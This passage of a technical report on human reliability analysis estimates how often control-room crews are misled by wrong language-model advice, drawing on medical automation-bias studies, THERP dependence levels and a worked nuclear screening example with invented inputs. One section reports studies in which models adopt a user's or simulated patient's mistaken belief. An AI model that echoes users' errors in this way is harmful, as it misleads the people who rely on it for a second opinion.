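where h is the unaided error rate in the situations where the advice is wrong. The formula assumes that wrong advice never rescues anyone who would have failed alone, and in the dermatology study it never did. There, h was 0.48 and s was 17 out of 48, or 0.35, which gives 0.66 as before. For the crew who err 1 per cent of the time, the residents' s of 0.16 gives b = 0.17, and the physicians' s gives 0.36.

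| Who received the wrong advice | b | Unaided error rate | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents reading ECGs | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
| Clinicians with a biased model | at least 0.38 | 0.27 | at least 0.15 |
| AI-trained physicians in Pakistan | 0.38 | not measured | up to 0.32 |
| Physicians answering dermatology questions | 0.66 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Very experienced mammogram readers | 0.55 | not measured | up to 0.45 |
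| Moderately experienced mammogram readers | 0.75 | not measured | up to 0.69 |
| Inexperienced mammogram readers | 0.80 | not measured | up to 0.75 |

Where nobody measured the unaided error rate, the table uses people's error rate with correct advice instead. If people would have made more errors alone, s is lower than the figure given.

Even after this conversion, the values vary nearly fivefold, and none comes from a control room. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis have used written cases or structured tasks. Participants can usually take their time reading a case, and no other problems arise while they think.

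*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* has the design closest to a control room simulator. Physicians examined six simulated patients with sepsis in a mock intensive care unit, with an experimenter playing the nurse, and had to prescribe fluids and drugs for the next hour. Some of the AI's recommendations were unsafe. A plant with a training simulator could copy this design.

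### What pushes b up

#### Time pressure

Rosbach and colleagues gave their pathology experts a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The experts moved from a right estimate to a wrong one in 19 of 280 cases both with and without the countdown. In those cases, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points with the countdown and 19 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight under time pressure. Earlier experiments had mixed results on whether people rely more on automation when time is short.

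Time pressure would raise b even if it did not change how people treat advice, because a crew who rejected a wrong diagnosis would have less time to find the right one. Checking can also be difficult regardless of time pressure. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more as the output becomes harder to verify independently. An assessor can at least measure how long it takes to compare a suggested diagnosis with the instruments.

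#### Confident wording and apparent evidence

Many authors expect fluent, assured language to increase over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but identified no study that tested it directly. The evidence is better for advice that appears to be backed by a source. In the dermatology study, physicians whose first answer was right abandoned it in 15 of 23 cases when they judged that a source supported the model's wrong answer, and in 2 of 25 cases when they saw no support.

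Chanda and colleagues did not assign good and bad citations at random, so the more convincing errors may simply have been harder to spot. But the dangerous situations in a screening assessment are the ones where wrong advice looks right, so the relevant over-trust rate is 15 out of 23, or 65 per cent, rather than the overall 35 per cent. With so few cases, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 81 per cent, even if the decisions were independent.

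#### Agreement with the user's own mistake

The physicians stayed wrong in all 44 decisions where both they and the model were initially wrong. People rarely correct themselves on a second look without new information, so the advice may not have caused this. But the wrong advice removed any chance that the model would act as a second opinion.

A language model can also pick up the mistake from the user. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* tested six models on 1,273 medical examination cases. Their accuracy fell markedly when a simulated patient expressed a biased belief, whereas an ordinary conversation changed it by no more than six points. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes a similar weakness with simulated clinicians, some of whom gave the model deliberately misleading reasoning. A model that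 adopts the user's mistake raises q and also gives the user less reason to look again. If a crew tells the model what they suspect, the assessor should therefore set b at 1 wherever the suspicion is wrong.

#### Long exposure to a reliable system

Over-trust tends to grow the longer a system works well. Stein describes "learned carelessness", in which people check less because checking has rarely been worthwhile. On this account, a review aid that is right 95 per cent of the time may do the most damage after its users have stopped looking for errors. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how the then president of Tesla tested Autopilot in 2016 and became so comfortable that he missed motorway exits while absorbed in emails and calls. They also cite a study in which drivers who first used a more capable system carried their trust over to others that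 might be less capable. Operators who use a good language model at home could likewise carry their trust over to a less capable system at work.

The main reason to doubt that the experiments are pessimistic enough is that participants saw errors often enough to have a chance to become suspicious. In the dermatology session, which took 20 to 30 minutes, the model was wrong on one decision in eight. The mammogram readers saw wrong suggestions in 12 of their last 40 cases, and the physicians in Pakistan in half of theirs. A crew might use a system for two years without noticing a mistake, and then get a wrong diagnosis during their first real tube rupture. An assessor who links b to q because of this has to treat the two together, but even one who doesn't has reason not to use an average from short trials.

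#### Experience and teams

Experience reduces over-trust but does not eliminate it. Very experienced mammogram readers still erred on 55 per cent of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong. In the pathology study, experts relied on the AI less if they had more years in the field or had been more confident in their unaided estimates, but those who were more confident while using the AI relied on it more. A licensed crew's confidence is therefore ambiguous evidence, because it may come from their own understanding or from the system's advice.

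A team in a control room may also miss what one person would miss. Stein cites an experiment in which teams were no better than individuals at responding to irregularities that the automation had failed to flag. An assessor should therefore not multiply one operator's b by another's as though they checked independently.

### The choices for b

An assessor can choose a value in four ways. The table gives the highest AI error rate at which the system still helps, using the earlier example of a crew who fail 1 per cent of the time alone (h = 0.01) and 0.5 per cent of the time with correct advice (a = 0.005).

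| Basis for the value | b | Tolerable q |
|---|---|---|
| Total over-trust | 1 | 0.50% |
| Worst subgroup in the experiments | 0.80 | 0.63% |
| Values for misleading information in IDHEAS-ECA | 0.51 | 0.99% |
| Cap borrowed from alarm response | 0.1 | 5.3% |

**Total over-trust** is the only true bound of the four, and replacing it with the worst experimental result relaxes the requirement on the AI by only a quarter. To double the tolerable error rate, an assessor would have to defend b = 0.5, and few of the studies support a value that low for convincing errors. In an emergency, where crews have minutes and the wrong answer fits what they can see, an assessor gains little by arguing for a value below 1 at the screening stage.

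It is also sensible to assume total over-trust when a warning is missing. Nearly all of the medical experiments gave people a wrong answer rather than no answer, so they provide little evidence of how often a crew would notice a problem on its own while the screen looked normal.

**The worst subgroup** is a reasonable choice where the crew have more time, such as when they receive advice during normal operation. The 0.80 comes from mammogram readers and is pessimistic for a licensed crew because the readers were inexperienced, had first seen a run of correct suggestions, and had no separate instrument to check suggestions against. The true value could still be higher. If the group had nine readers, they made 108 decisions with wrong suggestions, and the 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.87 before allowing for each reader having made 12 of those decisions. The setting also has to be comparable.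 A low b from radiologists who can reread an image at leisure does not transfer to operators whose plant is changing while they read.

**A cap from practice** limits the credit for human checking. The 0.1 that layer of protection analysis allows for an operator's response to an alarm is too optimistic for this purpose. Both cases require an operator to notice something wrong and act, but the 0.1 describes someone responding to a correct signal. An operator given wrong advice has no alarm to show that it is wrong, and the advice provides a plausible reason to disregard the evidence. The alarm figure is therefore closer to a than to b, and almost every value of b in the experiments is well above it.

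The cap is legitimate where a separate alarm would contradict the advice. Suppose a radiation alarm, independent of the AI, sounds in 80 per cent of the situations where the model misses a tube rupture. If crews fail to act on the alarm 10 per cent of the time, and always fail to act when there is no alarm, b is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2, or 0.28. The assessor would have to show that the alarm does not share instruments with the model. The 10 per cent figure is also optimistic for a crew who have just accepted an explanation that makes the alarm look like a fault.

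**Expert judgement** is the weakest basis by itself, as the pilots' mistaken predictions of their own behaviour suggest. It works better when the experts start from data and argue about differences. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, contains 27 tables of human error data from plant operation, simulators, laboratory experiments and other fields. One covers incomplete or unreliable information, and another lists situations in which a high percentage of people failed. The resulting IDHEAS-ECA value for a task that needs both understanding and decision-making is 0.51. This falls in the middle of the medical results, which is some evidence that it is realistic but also means that it is not pessimistic. Experts who want to use a value below the worst relevant experimental result should have to explain which feature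 of the control room justifies it.

### Which safeguards earn a lower value

An assessor should lower b for a safeguard only if somebody has tested it with wrong advice. Better average accuracy is not enough. In the comparison of formats by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, the best result of any format. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. But radiologists who saw the reasoning repeated the model's wrong diagnoses 30 per cent of the time, about as often as those who saw a plain diagnosis. The model was also right more often in the step-by-step format. These findings and the *JAMA* trial, in which explanations made no significant difference to the harm, give an assessor no reason to lower b for a system that explains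 its advice.

**Forming a judgement first**, as Hildebrandt recommends, has better support. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, reports an experiment in which both laypeople and physicians deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before making up their own minds.

In the dermatology study, every physician committed to an answer before seeing the model's, yet 35 per cent of those who were right still switched to wrong advice, rising to 65 per cent when the advice seemed well supported. Taking the upper limit of 81 per cent for s gives a b of about 0.81 for a crew who err 1 per cent of the time when working alone. A rule that operators must judge first could therefore justify lowering b from 1 to roughly 0.8 for convincing errors, but not to 0.3, and only if the crew have time to follow the rule.

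The effect of **training** seems to depend on its content. Stein reports that pilots benefit more from experiencing deliberate automation failures than from being warned about them, although some bias remains. General instruction does less. The physicians in Pakistan had spent 20 hours learning about language models, including how to evaluate their output critically, and still failed on about 38 per cent of the altered cases. A utility could reasonably claim credit for simulator sessions that include convincing but wrong advice, particularly if it records how often crews catch the errors, because that record measures b.

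**A warning about the particular answer** has shown promise in one randomised trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six cases with ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, which contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Their diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with errors, scores on those cases rose by about 15 points. These scores measure reasoning rather than failure rates, so they can't be converted to b. The traffic light would also be least useful when all of the models make the same mistake, and a green light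 on a wrong answer could raise b.

Accountability is harder to arrange. Stein cites experiments in which people who felt personally accountable made fewer omission and commission errors, while procedural compliance alone did not give the same protection. A procedure that tells the crew to verify the advice therefore does not by itself justify assuming less over-trust. The Nuclear AI Wiki also suggests making AI advice look different from the readings of qualified instruments. This is sensible design, but it does not justify a lower estimate either, because the assessor has no measured reduction in over-trust to attribute to it.

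### Under-trust

People can also err by rejecting correct advice, which raises *a*. In the dermatology study, the model was right and the physician initially wrong in 171 decisions, and the physician stayed wrong in 61 of them. In 6 other decisions, the physician was initially right but switched to a wrong answer even though the model was right. These 67 failures give the *a* of 0.10.

Failures of this kind can outweigh those from over-trust. In the whole study, physicians gave up a correct answer after wrong advice only 17 times, but missed 61 chances to correct a mistake. A physician who had accepted every answer from the model would have been wrong 12.5 per cent of the time, whereas the real physicians were wrong 17.4 per cent of the time with its help. Blind acceptance is not therefore a good policy in a plant, where the crew may be more accurate than the model and errors may be more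 serious, but an assessor has to count the errors that scepticism causes as well.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) found a similar loss in a randomised trial of 50 physicians, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Physicians with access to a language model had a median score of 76 per cent on written cases, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 points above the conventional group, a result that *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* calls sobering for supporters of human–AI collaboration. A utility that relied on the model's own test score would have expected a much larger benefit than the physicians got.

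Under-trust can also develop over time. The Nuclear AI Wiki warns that operators may stop reading a system whose output is usually generic or unhelpful, and then miss the one message that matters. Organisations can also train people to over-trust or under-trust a system. Kahn and colleagues compare two American missile defence systems. The Army's use of Patriot favoured the automation, and in 2003 its operators shot down two friendly aircraft, relying on wrong classifications. The Navy's use of AEGIS favoured human judgement, and Kahn and colleagues describe a case in which bias against the automation caused harm. The values of a and b therefore depend on the plant and its training, and an assessor should not reuse them when the same software is installed elsewhere.

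The assessor can use 1 as a cautious default for b, but a has no such default, because setting it as high as h rules out any benefit from the start. The assessor therefore needs to measure a in trials with right advice, and should enter the upper limit of the measured error rate. These trials are easier to run than trials with wrong advice, because nobody has to invent convincing mistakes.

The trials should include the safeguards the plant intends to use, because a safeguard that makes people more sceptical can raise a while lowering b. When the dermatology physicians saw no supporting source, they resisted 92 per cent of the wrong answers that contradicted their own correct answers, but adopted only 34 per cent of the right answers that would have corrected their mistakes. If the AI is wrong 2 per cent of the time, a safeguard that lowers b by 0.3 prevents 6 failures in 1,000, but an increase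 in a of just over 0.006 would cancel that gain.

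## Treating errors that occur together

An assessor who multiplies the crew's error rate by the AI's is making one of the most favourable assumptions possible. If each misses 1 problem in 10, multiplying implies that both will miss the same problem only 1 time in 100. The formula E = (1 − q)a + qb reduces to this product, q × h, when a is 0 and b equals h, which means that right advice always prevents a failure and wrong advice never misleads anyone.

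### Multiplying two miss rates

*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) uses this calculation to defend imperfect AI in laboratories. A team testing language models had concluded that they were unsafe for laboratory work because none identified more than 70 per cent of hazards. Radpour replies that researchers also look for hazards, and that a hazard gets through only if both the researcher and the AI miss it. A researcher who misses 20 per cent of hazards and an AI that misses 30 per cent would together miss 6 per cent.

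The 6 per cent figure is right only if the researcher and the AI miss hazards independently of each other. The hazards that both miss are a subset of those each one misses, so the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two individual rates. It also cannot be less than the sum of those rates minus 100 per cent, or less than zero. If the researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and the AI misses 30 per cent, the joint rate could therefore be anything from 0 to 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, the AI catches only hazards that the researcher would have caught anyway, so there is no gain from using it.

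| Radpour's scenario | Human misses | AI misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, at worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical researcher, weak AI | 20% | 40% | 8% | 20% |
| Typical researcher, average AI | 20% | 30% | 6% | 20% |
| Tired researcher on a night shift | 50% | 30% | 15% | 30% |

On the night shift, the AI misses fewer hazards than the researcher, so it helps even in the worst case. An assessor who doesn't know how the errors overlap can guarantee a gain only when the AI's miss rate is below the human's. This guarantee holds only if the AI doesn't influence the human's own search and the human acts on every real hazard the AI reports.

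Radpour recognises that people may ignore the AI's warnings or defer to its mistakes, and asks for benchmarks that measure how far human and AI errors overlap. But Radpour asserts, without data, that an advisory system's errors stay "largely uncorrelated" with human lapses of attention. This is plausible for lapses caused by fatigue, because a model does not get tired, but much less plausible for mistakes that come from the evidence itself.

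### Why the errors overlap

A crew and an AI often read the same instruments. Suppose each misdiagnoses 2 per cent of events, and half of those errors come from a faulty transmitter that feeds them both. Multiplying the two error rates gives a joint rate of 0.04 per cent, but the transmitter alone makes both wrong in 1 per cent of events, 25 times as often. Better training and a better model would not remove this shared error.

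Some cases are also hard for everyone. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a human reader to examine. If the reader and the software search separately, the probability that both miss a cancer is

P(both miss) = (reader's average miss rate × software's average miss rate) + covariance

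The covariance is positive if the cases that are hard for one tend to be hard for the other, and negative if the cases that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. In Radpour's example, suppose half of the hazards are easy and half are hard. The researcher misses 5 per cent of the easy ones and 35 per cent of the hard ones, and the AI misses 10 and 50 per cent. Their averages are still 20 and 30 per cent, but even if their misses are independent within each group, they jointly miss 9 per cent of hazards instead of 6.

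The effect is larger in real mammograms. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, re-analysed a trial in which 50 readers examined 180 mammograms, 60 of them with cancer, with and without such software. They classed 15 of the cancers as difficult because at least half of the readers missed them unaided. The software correctly marked 82 per cent of the easier cancers but only 27 per cent of the difficult ones. The 44 less skilled readers found 90 and 29 per cent respectively. If the software's misses and a reader's misses are independent within each group of cancers, about 14 per cent of all the cancers would be missed by both, whereas multiplying their overall miss rates gives 8 per cent.

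Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, collected seven clinical studies in which doctors answered alone, saw an AI's answer and then gave a final one. In five of the seven, the doctor's first answer and the AI's were both wrong at least 1.5 times as often as multiplying their error rates would predict, and in one of these the ratio was 2.4. Only two studies used a real AI. One, on spinal X-rays, showed almost no excess, but it had only 12 images. In the other, on 504 videos of colorectal lesions, both were wrong 13.0 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 6.3 per cent. The researchers simulated the AI in the other five studies, so the overlap there partly reflects how they distributed its errors across cases.

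### When the advice changes the judgment

Strigini and colleagues did not rely on the model of separate searches, because nothing guarantees that readers keep their own search apart from the software's marks. Their second model allows the marks to influence the reader in any way. For each class of cases, it is the same formula as the one for E. They illustrate it with invented figures of a realistic size:

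| Cases | Share in trial | Share in practice | q | a | b | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.143 |
| Difficult | 20% | 10% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.605 |

The overall failure rate in the trial is 0.235. An assessor who averaged q, a and b over all the trial cases before using the formula would get 0.210. That is too low, because the software fails most often on the difficult cases, where its failures also do the most harm.

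The difference b − a, which Strigini and colleagues call an importance index, shows where a better AI would help. It is 0.04 for the easy cases and 0.5 for the difficult ones. Making the software ten times more reliable on the easy cases would lower the failure rate in practice only from 0.189 to 0.187, even though these make up nine-tenths of the work. The same improvement on the difficult cases would lower it to 0.171. Improving the software cannot bring the failure rate for any class of cases below its value of a unless it also changes how people use correct advice.

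When the AI's advice sways the human, their joint failure rate can exceed the smaller of their individual rates. Working alone, the researcher misses 20 per cent of hazards and the AI misses 30 per cent. If the researcher overlooks everything the AI fails to report, and still misses 20 per cent of what it does report, together they miss 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 44 per cent. This is worse than either would do alone, and more than seven times the 6 per cent obtained by multiplying their individual rates.

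Povyakalo and colleagues found signs of such harm among the six most skilled mammogram readers. These readers detected 40 per cent of the difficult cancers without the software and 14.5 percentage points fewer with it (95 per cent confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). The less skilled readers gained 1.6 percentage points on the easier cancers. The original trial had reported no significant average effect, so gains and losses seem to have cancelled out. However, Povyakalo and colleagues defined the groups after seeing the data, so the true effect on the skilled readers could well be smaller.

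The colorectal study shows how far the product of two error rates can be from the final error rate. The doctors alone were wrong 23 per cent of the time and the AI 27 per cent. Multiplying these rates predicts that both would be wrong 6.3 per cent of the time, but both were wrong 13.0 per cent of the time, and the doctors' final answers were wrong 19.8 per cent of the time. Most of the increase from 13.0 to 19.8 per cent arose because a doctor who disagrees with an AI has to choose between two answers and can choose the wrong one. A crew deciding between a tube rupture and a feedwater fault face the same problem, because they cannot simply act on both diagnoses as a researcher can act on two hazard warnings.

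The value of b in trial data can be high even if the advice misled no one. Strigini and colleagues point out that, within a class of cases, human and software may both succeed on the easier ones and both fail on the harder ones without either affecting the other. Cheng, Ramos and Mosleh (2026), in *Bayesian belief network-based HRA dependency analysis*, similarly distinguish successive human errors that share a cause, such as a confusing procedure, from those where the first error changes the conditions for the second, for example by adding stress or using up time. An assessor needs to know which is happening before giving credit for a safeguard. Asking operators to form a judgment before they see the advice may reduce its influence, but it cannot correct a transmitter reading that misleads both them and the AI.

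### What a pair needs to beat both its members

Campagner and colleagues work out when a human and an AI together are more accurate than either alone, which researchers call complementarity or synergy. They describe each case with three digits, for the human's first answer, the AI's answer and the final answer, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Thus 101 means that the human was right, the AI was wrong and the human kept the right answer. Complementarity requires both of these conditions:

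P(101) − P(010) > P(110) − P(001)

P(011) − P(100) > P(110) − P(001)

The first makes the pair better than the AI alone, and the second makes it better than the human alone. Both follow from counting. For example, the pair beats the human only if more of the human's answers change from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

The conditions become simpler if the human never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, because P(110) and P(001) are then zero. The human then has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule the AI, and the AI has to be right in more than half of the cases where the human defers to it.

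| Study | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Right answers given up after wrong advice | Wrong answers corrected after right advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 9% | 16% |
| ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 14% | 41% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 10% | 81% |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 15% | 37% |
| Endoscopy: inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 15% | 34% |
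| Endoscopy: colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 22% | 34% |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 36% | 77% |

Only the X-ray, colitis and colorectal studies showed complementarity, but in all seven studies the doctors' final answers were more accurate than their first ones. An assessor comparing the aided crew with the unaided crew needs only the condition for beating the human. Also beating the AI would matter if the plant could let the AI decide alone, but an advisory system rules that out. The conditions describe totals, so a human-AI pair can satisfy them over a year of routine work and still do badly in the few events that could damage the reactor.

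### The five dependence levels in HRA

Nuclear analysts already have a way to treat human errors that occur together. The usual rules come from THERP (Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction), an early HRA method. The analyst rates how strongly a second action depends on the first, using one of five levels. *Human Failure Event Dependence* (Herberger and Boring, 2016) gives the formulas. In the table, p is the probability of the second error by itself, and the last column assumes that the first error also has a probability of 0.01.

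| Dependence | Probability of the second error after the first | With p = 0.01 | Both errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | p | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Low | (1 + 19p)/20 | 0.0595 | 0.000595 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6p)/7 | 0.151 | 0.00151 |
| High | (1 + p)/2 | 0.505 | 0.00505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |

The choice of level changes the joint probability by up to a factor of 100. However, every value in the last column is below 0.05, the NRC's screening floor for several errors made after an accident begins.

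These formulas have the same form as the one for over-trust, b = h + (1 − h)s, where s is the share of people who fail because of wrong advice, among those who would otherwise have been right. The five levels of dependence correspond to s = 0, 1/20, 1/7, 1/2 and 1. If an analyst treats the wrong advice as the first error, the values of s from the medical experiments, 0.16 to 0.75, run from just above moderate dependence to halfway between high and complete. Choosing low dependence would mean assuming that wrong advice misleads only one in twenty of the crews who would otherwise have been right. All of the medical experiments, and all seven studies that Campagner and colleagues collected, suggest a higher share.

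Herberger and Boring object that the THERP formulas can break the laws of probability. If the first event has a probability of 0.7 and the second 0.04, the two cannot happen together more than 4 per cent of the time, yet the formulas give 70 per cent for complete dependence and about 6 per cent even for low dependence. The objection is sound if 0.04 is the second event's overall probability, but not if it is the error rate of a crew working without advice, because wrong advice can make a crew err more often. The assessor must therefore decide what p stands for before using the table.

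A more basic limitation is that the levels link one human error to the next and do not account for advice that arrives between them. According to EPRI's *Establishing Minimum Acceptable Values for Probabilities of Human Failure Events* (2010), the rules were originally for sequential tasks in a process. In a common version, analysts choose the level partly by whether two actions share a crew, cues, a location and a time. They then apply the same probabilities whatever the reason for the dependence.

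Suppose a crew have mistaken a tube rupture for a feedwater fault. If the AI agrees with them, they always persist in the mistake, but if it names the rupture, they persist 30 per cent of the time. Their chance of a second error is 37 per cent if the AI agrees with one in ten of their mistakes, and 65 per cent if it agrees with half. The crew respond to the advice in the same way in both cases, but an analyst using the five levels would have to assign a different level of dependence to each. A single level cannot describe all eight combinations of earlier action, advice and response, so Hildebrandt's objection to the five levels in *SPAR-H* is sound.

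Cheng and colleagues replace the levels with a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability attached to each link. An analyst could add the advice as another cause, but would still have to find the probabilities. Their published case study, on opening relief valves by hand during a power failure, covers only causes that two human actions share.

### Which worst cases can hold at once

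Setting every quantity to the top of its range gives a valid upper limit on E, but that combination may not describe any real crew, because total over-trust raises b to 1 but also lowers a. If crews who always follow the AI also carry out the right procedure without mistakes, E equals q.

In the earlier example, crews fail 1 per cent of the time alone and 0.5 per cent of the time with right advice, and the tolerable AI error rate under total over-trust is 0.50 per cent. Suppose the failure rate with right advice consists of 0.4 percentage points from mistakes in carrying out the procedure and 0.1 from rejecting the advice. Crews who follow all advice would not make the second kind of error, so a, their failure rate with right advice, falls to 0.4 per cent and the tolerable AI error rate rises to 0.60 per cent.

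The strictest pairing, b = 1 with a as high as h, describes people who give up every right answer when the AI contradicts it but keep every wrong one. In all seven clinical studies, however, doctors were more likely to correct a wrong answer after right advice than to give up a right answer after wrong advice. The difference was small for the knee scans (16 against 9 per cent) and large for the X-rays (81 against 10 per cent).

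The strict pairing could still be close to the truth when the wrong answer looks more natural than the right one. If a radiation monitor is out of service during a tube rupture, a crew might readily accept "feedwater fault" and dismiss "tube rupture" as a false alarm. An assessor should therefore keep the strict pairing for situations like this one on the list of situations where wrong advice would look right. For other situations, it makes sense to calculate the strict version first. If the system passes, there is no need to settle which combinations are realistic. If it passes only with a lower value of a, the assessor has to show that crews accept right advice that often.

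An assessor can also make the worst case too severe by counting one influence twice. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a complex action that takes a long time, where an analyst might penalise both the complexity and the shortage of time. An assessor would make the equivalent mistake with over-trust by taking b = 0.8 from an experiment and then applying high dependence because the crew and the AI find the same cases hard. This raises b to 0.9, although the 0.8 already includes errors on cases that were hard for both.

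#### An unreliable system that people trust

Another doubtful combination is a high q with a high b. People tend to stop trusting a system that they often see fail, so a very unreliable AI may not keep its users' trust for long. Suppose q could be anywhere from 1 to 20 per cent and b anywhere from 0.3 to 0.9. The top of both ranges gives q × b = 0.18. If b instead falls steadily from 0.9 to 0.3 as q rises, the product peaks at about 0.07, when q is about 15 per cent. Excluding the unrealistic combination would therefore cut this part of the estimated risk by more than half.

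The counts reported by Campagner and colleagues do not show over-trust growing with reliability, although one of their findings might support that idea. In the four studies without complementarity, the AI was more accurate than the doctors, and doctors who overruled it were wrong more often than right. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But the doctors in those studies gave up only 9 to 15 per cent of their right answers after wrong advice, compared with 36 per cent in the colorectal study, where the AI was less accurate than the doctors. The doctors in the four studies did worse than the AI mostly because they kept 59 to 84 per cent of the wrong answers that it could have corrected, which looks more like under-trust. The studies used different tasks and different doctors, so the comparison does not show how one crew would respond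 to a better or worse system.

The main reason to keep the combined worst case, in which the AI is unreliable and people over-trust it, is that people base their trust on the reliability they see. A control room AI might give a thousand routine suggestions a year and get two of them wrong, but be wrong 20 per cent of the time in emergencies. The crew would learn to trust it during routine work and still trust it when they faced their first tube rupture. Strigini and colleagues describe a similar problem in screening, where fewer than 1 per cent of patients have cancer and the software rarely misses one, so readers may never see enough misses to notice a change in its reliability. An update can also suddenly make a system worse, before its users have any reason to trust it less.

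The case for keeping the corner, where q and b are both high, is stronger for emergency advice. If a system earned its reputation on easier work, one would expect it to be wrong more often in an emergency (high q) and crews to accept its wrong advice anyway (high b). An assessor could reasonably drop the corner for frequent tasks where the crew soon find out whether the advice was right, such as predicting when a tank will need refilling. Before doing so, the assessor should record how often crews accept wrong suggestions after several months of use.

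### Several advisers built on one model

A utility might try to lower q by having one AI check another, or by asking three and taking the majority answer. If each of three advisers is wrong 5 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.7 per cent of the time. But if all three run on the same language model with different instructions, they may misread the same alarm in the same way. If they always fail together, the majority is wrong 5 per cent of the time, as often as a single adviser.

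A majority vote can be wrong more often than a single adviser. Three advisers who are each wrong in 5 per cent of cases give 15 wrong answers per 100 cases. Two wrong answers in the same case make a wrong majority, so at worst, when the errors always fall in pairs, the majority is wrong in 7.5 per cent of cases. The rule that joint failure cannot exceed the smallest error rate applies only to cases where every adviser is wrong.

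*Completion of EPRI Credible Dependent Failure Mechanisms (CDFM) Methodology* (Thornsbury, Julius and colleagues, 2026) describes a new method for human errors that suggests how to model the shared part. The analyst looks for a believable cause that could defeat a whole group of actions and adds it to the fault tree as a single event that makes all of them fail. If the actions' separate probabilities of a thinking error are similar, roughly within a factor of ten, the analyst can give the shared event the lowest of them. Peer reviewers in April 2026 found no fundamental flaws but asked for more documentation of the technical basis.

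For AI advisers, the shared event would be the underlying model misreading the situation. Using the lowest error rate among the advisers, 5 per cent here, assumes that checking one another does not reduce their errors. To claim a lower rate, the assessor needs evidence that some of their errors have separate causes. Suppose tests show that the shared event has a probability of 4 per cent and that the remaining errors are independent. The majority of the three advisers is then wrong about 4 per cent of the time, only slightly less often than a single adviser.

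Using several advisers built on the same model can also increase over-trust. Operators who see three matching diagnoses may mistake them for three independent opinions and see less reason to check the instruments. The assessor should therefore not lower b because the advisers agree, and b = 1 is the sensible value when they are all wrong in the same way.

Hildebrandt's requirement that advisory agents use different underlying models should help, but different models may have learned from similar material, and in a plant they will often read the same instruments. The assessor can measure how often two advisers are wrong on the same case by giving both the same test cases. If each gets 30 of 600 wrong and their errors are independent, both should be wrong on only one or two cases. If both are wrong on 12, the observed joint error rate is 2 per cent, with a 95 per cent upper limit of about 3.2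 per cent. Multiplying the two error rates would have given 0.25 per cent.

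## A screening assessment worked through with numbers

The inputs to this example are invented, so its results are not evidence about any real plant or model.

A feedwater fault sets off alarms in a control room, and a few minutes later a steam generator tube begins to leak. The symptoms overlap, so the crew could easily attribute them all to the first fault. A language model receives the same alarm and instrument readings and shows a suggested diagnosis on a separate screen. The crew fail if they have not identified the leak within 15 minutes. The assessor compares this arrangement with the same crew using the same alarms and procedures without the model. Before calculating anything, the assessor writes down a decision rule: accept the system if the crew fail less often with it than without it, even on the pessimistic values.

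The example covers only the diagnosis. Whaley and colleagues allow this if the PSA has a separate event for the action, so the assessor has to confirm that the plant's PSA includes a separate event for mistakes in carrying out the procedure.

### The inputs

In 600 test cases, all of them abnormal events of this kind, the model gave 6 wrong answers. As in the earlier example, the 95 per cent upper limit on its error rate is just under 2 per cent. The assessor doubles this to a pessimistic q = 0.04 because test cases are tidier than real events. Two of the earlier allowances for test scores would alone raise the limit to 4.0 per cent, if graders miss 5 per cent of the errors and the test leaves out 2 per cent of the demands. In that case, q = 0.04 leaves no margin for a software update or for real events that are harder than the test cases.

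For over-trust, the assessor sets b = 1, so every wrong or missing diagnosis ends in failure.

We assume that correct advice halves the crew's errors, so a = h/2. In two experiments, correct advice reduced errors by more than half. When the model in the dermatology study was right, the physicians' wrong answers fell by 61 per cent. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) had engineering students supervise a simulated spacecraft life-support system and repair its faults. Students without help diagnosed about 91 per cent of the faults correctly, and those given correct automated diagnoses got about 100 per cent. Neither experiment involved licensed crews, so our assumption is plausible but still needs testing.

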